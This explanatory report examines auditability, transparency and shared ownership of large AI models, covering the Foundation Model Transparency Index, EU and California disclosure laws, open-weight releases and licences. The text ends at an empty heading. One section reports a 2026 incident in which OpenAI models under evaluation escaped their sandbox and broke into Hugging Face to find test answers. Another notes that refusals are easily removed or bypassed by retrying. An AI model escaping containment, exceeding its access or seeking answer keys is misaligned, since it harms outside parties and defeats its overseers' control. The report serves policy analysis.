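# Auditability, transparency and shared ownership of large AI models: what each requires and how it could be implemented

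## What the three requirements ask for, and what a large model consists of

Researchers, campaigners and some governments ask for auditability, transparency and shared ownership of large AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Auditability means that outsiders can check what a developer claims about its model. Transparency means that information about the model reaches people outside the company. Shared ownership means that several parties hold rights over the model, instead of one company. People often ask for all three together, which causes confusion because a measure that delivers one may do nothing for the others. For example, publishing a model's documentation doesn't give anyone a vote over the model, and people who do have a vote still need a way to check the documentation.

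It also matters whether "the model" means a file of numbers, the long computation that produced the file, or a product that changes from month to month.

### From data to product

At the core of a large model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number, its weight, and a large model often has hundreds of billions of weights. Training sets them, and from then on they determine how the model turns input into output. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes one particular input. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, write the process as a chain. Cut the model into consecutive blocks of layers, and block *i* computes

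Xᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁; θᵢ)

where X₀ is the user's input, θᵢ stands for the weights of that block, and Xᵢ for the activations that go on to the next block. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations are new every time. Anyone who wants to reconstruct what the model did with a given question needs both.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a model into six stages. Developers first collect data, mostly from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some harmful or private material. In the next stage, pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which is a large part of why a leading system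 now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. Training can resume from a checkpoint after a failure, and an investigator can compare checkpoints to find out when a capability appeared.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge, which the developer then refines in post-training. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on narrower material. The experts give the example of a general model that learns from a large collection of radiological images. Developers also reward good answers and penalise bad ones. Post-training takes less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour, and it produces much of a model's manner, including what it refuses to do. Anyone who holds the weights can undo that work by fine-tuning the model again.

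The developer then builds a product, such as ChatGPT, a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. The developer may release the product to the public or only to its own staff. After release, the developer keeps changing it through more fine-tuning or by connecting it to new databases, without repeating the expensive pre-training.

An outsider who wanted to follow a model through all this would need different evidence at each point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list more than thirty kinds of information that an auditor might ask for. Sorted by stage, the main ones are these:

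| Stage | What an outsider would have to see | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training data, or at least a summary of it | Whether private, copyrighted or dangerous material went in |
| Pre-training | The architecture, the checkpoints, the logs of training runs and chips | Whether the developer trained the model it describes, at the scale it states |
| Post-training | A version with few safeguards; test results with their prompts and scoring rules | What the model can do when it does not refuse |
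| Product | The standing instructions to the model, and the rules that send a question to one model or another | Whether the model under test behaves like the one that users meet |
| Release | Approval emails, board minutes, interviews with staff | Who judged the model safe, and on what evidence |
| Updates | System logs, incident reports, user complaints | Whether earlier findings still hold |

The weights are the most valuable item on the full list, but downloading them does not give someone access to other items, such as the board minutes. Companies keep most of the other items private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and safeguard most advanced models, and least about models that companies use only internally.

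### Checking, knowing, understanding, answering for

Auditability means that a qualified outsider can check claims about a model or its developer against evidence the developer does not control. An evaluator who reads only documents the company picked can find mistakes in them but cannot know what the company left out. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. At high levels of assurance, the auditor has to confirm that every relevant system, training run and decision process has been identified. Since nearly all the evidence starts out on the developer's machines, auditability is a matter of degree, limited by the access the auditor gets.

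Transparency means that people outside the developer can get information about a model, whether or not they can check that information. Brundage and colleagues use the word only for fully public disclosure, while others also apply it to confidential reports to a regulator. The wider sense is harmless as long as the writer says who receives the information.

Transparency and auditability can each exist without the other. A developer can publish a long safety document that nobody can test. It can also let an auditor verify one figure, such as the computing power used in training, while the public learns only that the company's statement was true. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats access (the ability to interact with a system and obtain data about it) and verification (the ability to confirm claims about it) as separate capacities,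 each with its own unsolved technical problems.

Neither is the same as explainability, which means understanding why a model gave a particular answer. Having every weight and activation is not enough for that, because researchers still understand poorly how these numbers produce behaviour. An auditor can establish that a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times out of 100 without being able to explain what happened inside the model the one time it didn't refuse.

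Accountability, by contrast, means that someone answers for the result, by paying damages, repairing the fault or losing a licence. Audits supply evidence for this, and a good audit record may help to clear a developer that behaved responsibly. But an audit does not increase accountability if nobody has the duty or the power to act on its report.

### Ownership as five rights

Shared ownership is the division among several parties of some or all of the rights that make up ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), which its editors revised in January 2026, sets out the view that private ownership is "a bundle of rights, which may vary from case to case". For a large model, five rights in the bundle matter:

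- to use: to run the model and build on it;
- to decide: to settle how to train it, what it should refuse, who gets it and when to switch it off;
- to earn: to receive a share of the income it brings;
- to exclude: to keep others from running or copying it;
- to transfer: to sell these rights or give them away.

Some philosophers reject the view that ownership is a bundle of rights and see property as one substantial relation between a person and a thing. Among those who accept the bundle view, many regard the right to exclude others as the key to ownership, while others put more emphasis on the owner's power to decide what a resource is used for.

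That dispute reappears almost unchanged in writing about AI. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) defines a model as community owned if a user can access it only with the community's approval, so ownership depends on the power to exclude. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a resource is a commons if the group holds the decision rights and decides collectively, and that how easily the group can keep outsiders away affects only how hard the commons is to sustain. A project could pass one test and fail the other, for example if a community controlled every copy of a model but a single manager directed its training.

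Garrido-Merchán builds on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that users had governed jointly, some of them for centuries. Ostrom distinguished these from open access, where anyone may take from the resource and no rules apply. A freely downloadable model is closer to open access than to a jointly governed fishery, since its users have no say in how it develops. Ostrom also found that lasting arrangements tend to have monitors who answer to the members. This connects shared ownership to auditability, because co-owners who cannot inspect a model have to rely on the manager's description of it.

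Unlike physical property, weights can be copied without taking anything from the original holder, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes them as "excludable until leaked". The law may offer little help after a leak. Copyright requires human authorship, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) considers weights less likely than source code to qualify, although no court has settled this. The right to exclude others therefore depends heavily on contracts and secrecy, and each new co-owner who receives a full copy is another party who could end that secrecy for all the owners by leaking it.

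### Four arrangements that pull the requirements apart

When a developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download but keeps the training data secret, everyone gains the right to use the model and, if the licence allows it, to pass on copies. The developer gives up most of its power to exclude others. Outsiders can examine the model for as long as they like, so they can check claims about its behaviour, but not a claim that no medical records were used in training. They also have no say in what the next version will be like. Such releases vary a good deal in how open they are, and Garrido-Merchán counts "openwashing", presenting something as more open than it is, among the main threats to shared governance of AI.

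A closed model can be made easier to audit by giving outside evaluators more access. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see it and publish their evidence and conclusions instead of the information itself. Because the public still cannot see the underlying material, this access increases auditability much more than transparency. It does not change who owns the model, and Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess.

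A company can list on the stock exchange while its founders keep control of the votes. If the founders hold a tenth of the shares at ten votes each and the public holds the rest at one vote each, the founders have 100 votes for every 90 the public has. Thousands of people share the right to earn and can sell their shares whenever they like, but only a few have the right to decide. A share gives its holder no right to use the model or to look inside it. Independent auditors check the company's published accounts, but they examine revenue and debts and are not hired to test a model.

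In the most unusual arrangement, contributors train a model jointly and none of them has a full copy. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a run by their company, Pluralis, in which 330 contributor machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a language model of 8.6 billion weights over 40 days. Pluralis cut the model into seven blocks and each machine held one, so it had only one θᵢ in the chain above. Joint training does not usually divide the model this way. *Orion-100B*, a post on Macrocosmos' company blog, names three earlier efforts in which every participant had to hold the whole model.

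Withholding the full copy is meant to protect the right to earn. Long and colleagues argue that contributors can share revenue only while customers have to go through the group, and a member with all the weights could serve those customers alone. A member might still collect every block over time by leaving and rejoining under new names. To prevent this, Long and colleagues propose to keep transforming the blocks so that those collected at different times don't work together. They have tested this on models of about half a billion and one billion weights, far smaller than leading systems.

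Avraham and colleagues write of "collectively owned models", but it is unclear how much ownership the operators of the 330 machines gained. Pluralis itself ran the first and last blocks, and its machines saved the checkpoints from which new machines started, so the company was well placed to assemble a complete copy of the model, whether or not the contributors could. Training continued even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. This is a good engineering result, but it also means that a contributor who objected could not have stopped the training by leaving. Transparency was high by comparison, with published code and a public dataset.

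### Why people want this, and why others resist

The argument for auditability begins with a conflict of interest, because developers gain from releasing models quickly and also judge whether those models are safe. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", since it is rarely possible to tell from published material whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result.

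The usual argument for sharing control is that power is concentrated. Only a handful of firms and states have the computing clusters that the most advanced models require, so a few boards and ministries make decisions that affect everyone else.

Shared ownership also concerns the people whose work went into the training data and who receive nothing back. *The Right to AI* (2025) calls it "data enclosure" when companies train on publicly available data and then restrict or sell the result. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) compares what is happening to the scientific literature with what happened to England's common lands, which landowners turned into private property between about 1600 and 1800. Open weights only partly address this complaint, because they give contributors a model to use but no income from it.

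The objections apply unevenly to the three requirements. Theft is a concern whenever more people or machines get access to the weights, and Reuel and colleagues accept that broad access to some systems may conflict with keeping them secure. The risk of misuse counts most against open release, because a developer cannot recall released weights, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. It is a much weaker objection to a closed-door audit.

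The standing objection to audits is their cost, which rises with the level of assurance. A careful company that pays for one may fall behind a rival that does not. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. The practical objection to shared ownership is that it is slow, since co-owners have to agree before they act, and a dangerous fault may need a repair the same day.

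## What developers publish about their models

Most of what the public knows about a leading AI model comes from documents its developer wrote. Publishing them costs the company far less than letting in an auditor and allows it to keep the weights secret. No single document covers everything, so readers have to consult several to learn how a model was developed, how it behaves and what its developer will do if it proves dangerous.

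### Cards, frameworks, reports and summaries

A model card briefly describes one model's intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, its scores on standard tests and its known weaknesses. A system card covers the whole product, including filters and tools, and for a leading model it can run to hundreds of pages, many of them on safety tests. Both tend to leave out basic facts about how the model is built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on what they disclose. Six of them, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for information such as the model's size and architecture.

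A safety framework describes a company's procedures rather than a particular model. The developer names the abilities it considers dangerous, such as giving expert help with biological weapons, sets a threshold for each, and promises safeguards once a model crosses it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that the largest developers must cover in their frameworks, from protecting unreleased weights against theft to the risks of models used only internally. Each company still chooses its own thresholds. Because a framework consists of promises about future models, it contains no test results.

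In a risk report, a developer estimates how likely its models are to cause serious harm and argues that its safeguards are good enough. Readers usually get the conclusions and a summary of the evidence, while the full test records stay inside the company. Some developers report at fixed intervals instead of at each release. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that METR and other evaluators favour this because a company that has to finish its assessment before a launch is tempted to rush it.

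A training-data summary describes where the data came from, such as public collections, crawled websites, licensed archives, users' conversations and text generated by other AI models. It doesn't include the data itself, so a novelist usually can't tell from it whether the developer used a particular book.

### How the index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure what developers publish about their models. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and several other universities have run it since 2023. They use "foundation model" to mean a large general-purpose model. The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what went into the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what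 earns the point, and a sample answer. Each is worth one point, so a company gains as much by naming its cloud provider as by publishing a risk evaluation.

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to fill in a report on their flagship model, and seven did. The team compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, that it considered too important to leave out. Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 answers. They agreed on 89.4 per cent and settled the rest by discussion.

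Each company then received its provisional scores and had a week to respond. Many contested their scores in long email exchanges and meetings. On average, a company clarified or corrected about 19 answers and gained 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the average final score. The index therefore also leads companies to disclose information that was not public before. But it partly measures how much work a company is willing to put in, and companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others.

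The first indicator, on how the developer acquired its training data, shows how strict the scoring is. The seven possible methods are using existing public datasets, crawling the web, taking data from the company's own products, licensing it, having people create or label it, generating it with AI models, and anything else. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* reproduces OpenAI's answer for its o3 model, which is a sentence from the system card. OpenAI wrote that it used "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, information obtained through partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. The scorers gave this a 0 because it does not state the exact methods clearly.

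OpenAI's sentence doesn't give a reader enough information to complete the seven boxes. The public information could come from ready-made datasets or from OpenAI's own crawler. OpenAI doesn't say there whether it trained on text from other AI models, and the word "including" means it may have used other methods too. The sample answer that would earn the point is only slightly longer. Its imaginary developer names crawling, licensing and AI-generated data, and rules out human-made data and data from its own products. It doesn't have to identify websites or suppliers, because other indicators cover those. Two questions later, OpenAI did earn a point for naming its crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it.

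### The scores of December 2025

The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the history of the index, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so have reason to ask questions. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The averages also differed widely by subject:

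| Subject | Share of possible points, on average |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and content of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and water | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Release (terms of use, change logs and the like) | 69% |
| Rules for users | 69% |
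| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

Companies write most about what they need to publish anyway to sell a product. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that many regard computing power as a competitive advantage. Google, for example, would not say how much computing power it used because the figure could give rivals an idea of its methods. IBM earned every point on data and computing, so disclosing that much is possible. But IBM said its model cost $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs, and it probably had fewer secrets to protect.

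The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the index changed. The team wrote 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and kept only nine unchanged, and it added low scorers such as xAI. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent. Some companies also disclose less than they did before. AI21 Labs no longer states how much text it trained on, and OpenAI no longer names its computing provider, which it gave as Microsoft Azure in 2024. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores describe models that were current in May 2025.

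### Duties to publish

Training data has been among the weakest subjects in all three editions, and European law now requires developers to disclose some information about it. Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission dates this duty from August 2, 2025, and its *General FAQ* explains that the summary is partly meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights. Providers must list the websites that supplied the most data but can disclose less about licensed material, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, adds that the summary must be public by the time the model goes on the EU market.

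The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026, although some older models have until 2027. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), posted on August 7, counted 39 summaries and 20 models that still seemed to lack one. Wan and colleagues point out that the Act requires little public disclosure beyond the summary. Companies can sign a Code of Practice as a way of complying, but the code only encourages them to consider publishing more.

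California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, focuses on catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a model will commit serious crimes without human oversight, evade control or help make weapons of mass destruction, and thereby contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

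When any of these developers releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days.

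Under SB 53, developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years so that an investigator with the power to demand it could compare the two versions. The law does not require developers to describe their training data, which a separate California law covers. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

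### The breach that OpenAI did not have to report

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. An incident in July 2026 apparently did not qualify, though many people would have expected it to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

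The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

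The breach injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so Arnold and Llerena rule out the first three. The fourth applies only if all its conditions are met. The models may have deceived OpenAI when they bypassed its restrictions, or they may just have used every available means to solve the task. The evaluation was meant to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena think the exception for evaluations arguably does not apply. KQED, by contrast, reads the law as expressly excluding this kind of test. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a single break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties.

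*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) states outright that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting. Arnold and Llerena's "arguably" is safer because the fourth definition leaves so much room for argument.

The public would have learned little from a mandatory report anyway. Such a report must include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The state exempts these reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027. The public knows about the breach because both companies chose to announce it. An outside team later investigated on terms agreed with OpenAI.

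In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, considered the gap a mistake. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described the narrow definition as the law.

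### When a complete document misleads

The index's scorers judge whether an answer is specific, but they cannot inspect the training data to check whether it is true. OpenAI's vague sentence about its data earned no point, though a specific lie would have earned one. The same objection applies to published documentation in general, since a company can fill in every field and still give a false picture.

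Selective disclosure is harder to detect than lying because every published statement may be accurate. Twelve of the thirteen companies in the index published results of tests of their models' abilities. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and no company disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with its training data. If the questions were in the training data, a model may score 90 per cent largely from memory, making the published figure correct but misleading. Only four companies evaluated risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Wan and colleagues see a commercial reason for publishing ability tests more often than risk evaluations: good test scores help to sell a model, while admitting a risk may invite lawsuits.

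Supporters of disclosure usually argue that a published claim at least gives outsiders something to check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's SB 53 because it lets companies design their own safety practices but has them disclose evidence that public bodies can verify. An early example of outside checking came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to produce a report required by its own published framework. The framework required a report on safeguards against deception and sabotage whenever a model reached a "high" risk level, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity (Intelligibberish, *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law*, 2026). This is an accusation, not a finding, but the group could make it without access to OpenAI's systems.

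SB 53 gives such complaints some legal force. A large developer faces a penalty if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about it. But the law exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and only California's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of any large developer's annual revenue.

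The threat of a penalty also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. If it promises only "appropriate safeguards", an auditor has almost nothing to test. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. More detail would not solve the completeness problem, because only someone who sees a company's internal records can discover that it ran ten tests and published seven.

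## Open weights and fully open models

When a developer releases its model's weights, outsiders can run their own tests, including any whose results the developer chose not to publish. Many strong models now have downloadable weights, most of them from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. Developers vary widely in what else they release, and that determines which of their claims others can check.

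### Degrees of openness

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts releases into three classes by how many of 17 components the developer includes. Each class contains everything in the one below it. Many releases include little more than the weights, so they don't qualify for even the lowest class.

| Release | What the developer adds | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | The final weights and enough information to run them | Running, testing and changing the model |
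| Class III, "open model" | Architecture, technical report, test results, model card, data card | An account of the model's abilities and an outline of its data |
| Class II, "open tooling" | Code for training, running and testing the model; the test questions | Repeating the developer's published tests |
| Class I, "open science" | Training datasets, the code that prepared them, checkpoints, logs, a research paper | Following the model from data to final weights, or training a similar one |

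According to the framework, a Class III release is not enough to confirm all of a developer's claims. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference in Brussels, list end-to-end auditing as a benefit of Class I only.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a single threshold instead of classes. Its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024 requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The definition falls roughly between Class II and Class I because it requires the code that prepared the data but not always the data itself.

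Few models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. The organization's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, lists five that passed a trial by volunteers, including OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about data that the definition requires.

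### Must the training data be public?

Under the OSI definition, a developer has to describe all its training data, including how it obtained and filtered the data, and say where others can get the parts that are public or for sale. For data that it is not allowed to share, such as patients' records, a description is enough. In an example from OSI's FAQ, a hospital uses such a description to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' data.

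OSI defends this partly on legal grounds, because laws that allow a company to train on a text often forbid it to pass the text on. All Things Open, an open-source conference and publisher, gives the EU's copyright exceptions as an example. If the definition required every document, open-source AI would be limited to material that anyone may copy, which would exclude most medical models. OSI also rejects the comparison between training data and source code, because programmers change an ordinary program by editing its source code and rebuilding it, while people who change a trained model usually start from its weights.

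Many free-software advocates reject this compromise. Kuhn (2024) writes in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that OSI's definition now differs significantly from what most such advocates believe. A reader's comment on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, quotes the objection that optional data is a "loophole" which devalues the term "open source" everywhere else. The Free Software Foundation takes a milder position. It would call a system trained on secret medical data nonfree, but thinks using it could be "ethically excusable", as quoted in a presentation by OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source organisations. The presentation also includes the opposite complaint, that the definition requires too much, since people have built thousands of variants of Llama without its training code.

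Those variants show that people can adapt a model without seeing its data, but they can't fully audit it without the data. If the data is secret, auditors have only the developer's description of it. A skilled person could in principle test that description by training an equivalent system, but for a leading model that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. OSI's definition may therefore suit people who want to build on a model but be too weak for people who want to check it. OSI has reopened discussion of the definition, and in November 2026 it announced the first of a series of meetings on its future (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source AI Salons*, 2026).

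### Permissive and restrictive licences

A model's licence states what people may do with the files. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two widely used permissive licences, let anyone use, change, sell and share the files for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright notice and the licence text.

Meta's licence for Llama 2 also allowed most commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta. The licence prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models, along with a list of other uses. *The Model Openness Framework* does not count this as an open-source licence, and a model released under such terms does not qualify even for Class III, however many components come with it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, makes a similar distinction in its database, which lists DeepSeek-V3.2's weights as "unrestricted"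 and Kimi K2 Thinking's as "restricted use".

Restrictions are not always commercial. The BigScience research collaboration, which Garrido-Merchán cites as an example of collective work on a model, trained BLOOM on a public supercomputer and released it under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. OSI's volunteers thought BLOOM would probably have met OSI's definition of open source AI under different licence terms.

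It is unclear how well either kind of licence works for weights. *The Model Openness Framework* treats weights as data and notes that most permissive software licences don't mention data. In theory, a developer could use that gap to demand royalties once many people depend on its model, though nobody has tested this in court. The framework therefore recommends licences designed for data. Restrictive licences also fail to deter criminals, although their lists of forbidden uses do deter law-abiding companies.

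### What outsiders can do with the weights

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model as often as they like without telling the developer what they are testing. They can also record its activations while it answers, which evaluators of closed models often cannot do. They can modify the model, for example by training it further in a neglected language or by reducing its refusals to find out what it can do.

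Anyone with the weights of two versions of a model can also compare them. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows which numbers changed and by how much, and putting the same questions to both versions shows how the answers changed. With a closed model, users can compare answers only while the developer keeps the old version available. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open weights give users a dependable base that the provider can't alter or withdraw.

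The weights reveal much less about the training data. Apertus, a Swiss model, has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 GB at two bytes each. Its developers trained it on some 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), very roughly 60,000 GB of text. The weights are hundreds of times smaller than the text, so nobody can recover all of the text from them. Models do memorise some passages, though. If a researcher gets a model to reproduce a page of a novel, that is good evidence that the page was in the training data, but failing to do so is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

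People also can't learn from a model's weights how its developer behaved or what a hosted service is running. A website that offers a well-known open-weight model may be using a compressed copy or a different model, and its users can't easily tell.

### What the training data adds

Fully open models remove some of these limits. Ai2 publishes OLMo's training data, code and checkpoints. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

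With access to the training data, a novelist can search for her own book instead of guessing from a summary. An evaluator can search for the questions in a standard test to see whether a high score might come from memorization. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. A match shows that the model was trained on those words, but not that the matching document caused the answer.

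Some experiments require researchers to change the training data as well as see it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a model that had never read about biological threats would be harder to misuse. The researchers trained a set of models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on ordinary data and others on data with the relevant texts filtered out. Because the models were otherwise comparable, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the missing texts. They could not have done this with a finished model, because there is no reliable way to remove a document's influence from its weights.

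Such experiments use small models because training is expensive. Even Apertus is less than a tenth the size of the largest open-weight models, and findings from small models may not hold for large ones.

### Holding a trillion weights

The right to examine a model is of little use without the hardware to run it. At one byte per weight, a model with one trillion weights fills 1,000 GB. A common type of AI processor has 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights takes at least thirteen of them. That minimum rises to twenty-five at two bytes per weight and falls to seven at half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy. Running the model also takes memory for activations and the text of the conversation.

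Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Amazon's Ergo, for example, uses about 55 billion of its roughly 1.1 trillion weights. This saves a lot of computation but much less memory, because the selection changes from one token to the next, so all the weights have to stay available.

Changing a model can take far more memory than running it. Fine-tuning every weight in the usual way also requires storing a correction for each weight and a running record of earlier corrections, for a total of about 16 bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need 16,000 GB, or 200 processors with 80 GB each. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones.

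These costs prevent many people who are free to download the largest models from running them. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla reports, 27 per cent named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, making this the most common one. People with less hardware can use smaller models, but the best model that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below the leading model on the index that Mozilla uses.

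Auditors can also rent access by the token, which is often cheap. AISI estimates that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But an auditor who rents has to trust that the host is running the model it advertises, which removes one of the main advantages of open weights.

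### A release that nobody can take back

Open weights give criminals the same freedom as auditors. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, filter dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. The developer can publish a safer version later but cannot make anyone switch.

The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which fine-tuning can undo. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

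Defenders of open release argue that only marginal risk should count, meaning the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. By this standard, a model's ability to explain a hacking technique matters little if manuals already explain it. The comparison also includes closed models, because their safeguards fail too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours open release combined with investment in safeguards, notes that users can still trick even heavily protected closed models into answering.

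This is a fair test for a single release, but the result depends on what the release is compared with. When someone tricks a closed model, its developer may notice and close the account, but nobody monitors a private copy of an open model. The baseline also changes, because each new open model becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next. A series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can therefore add up to a large one.

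Both sides of the debate over open weights can cite the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders; a ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. The breach doesn't refute this objection, because Hugging Face is an AI company with staff who can use such a model for defence, and most hospitals have no such staff.

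In the United States, developers remain largely free to decide how open to make their models. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models reportedly did not cover open models at that time.

### Safeguards that resist removal

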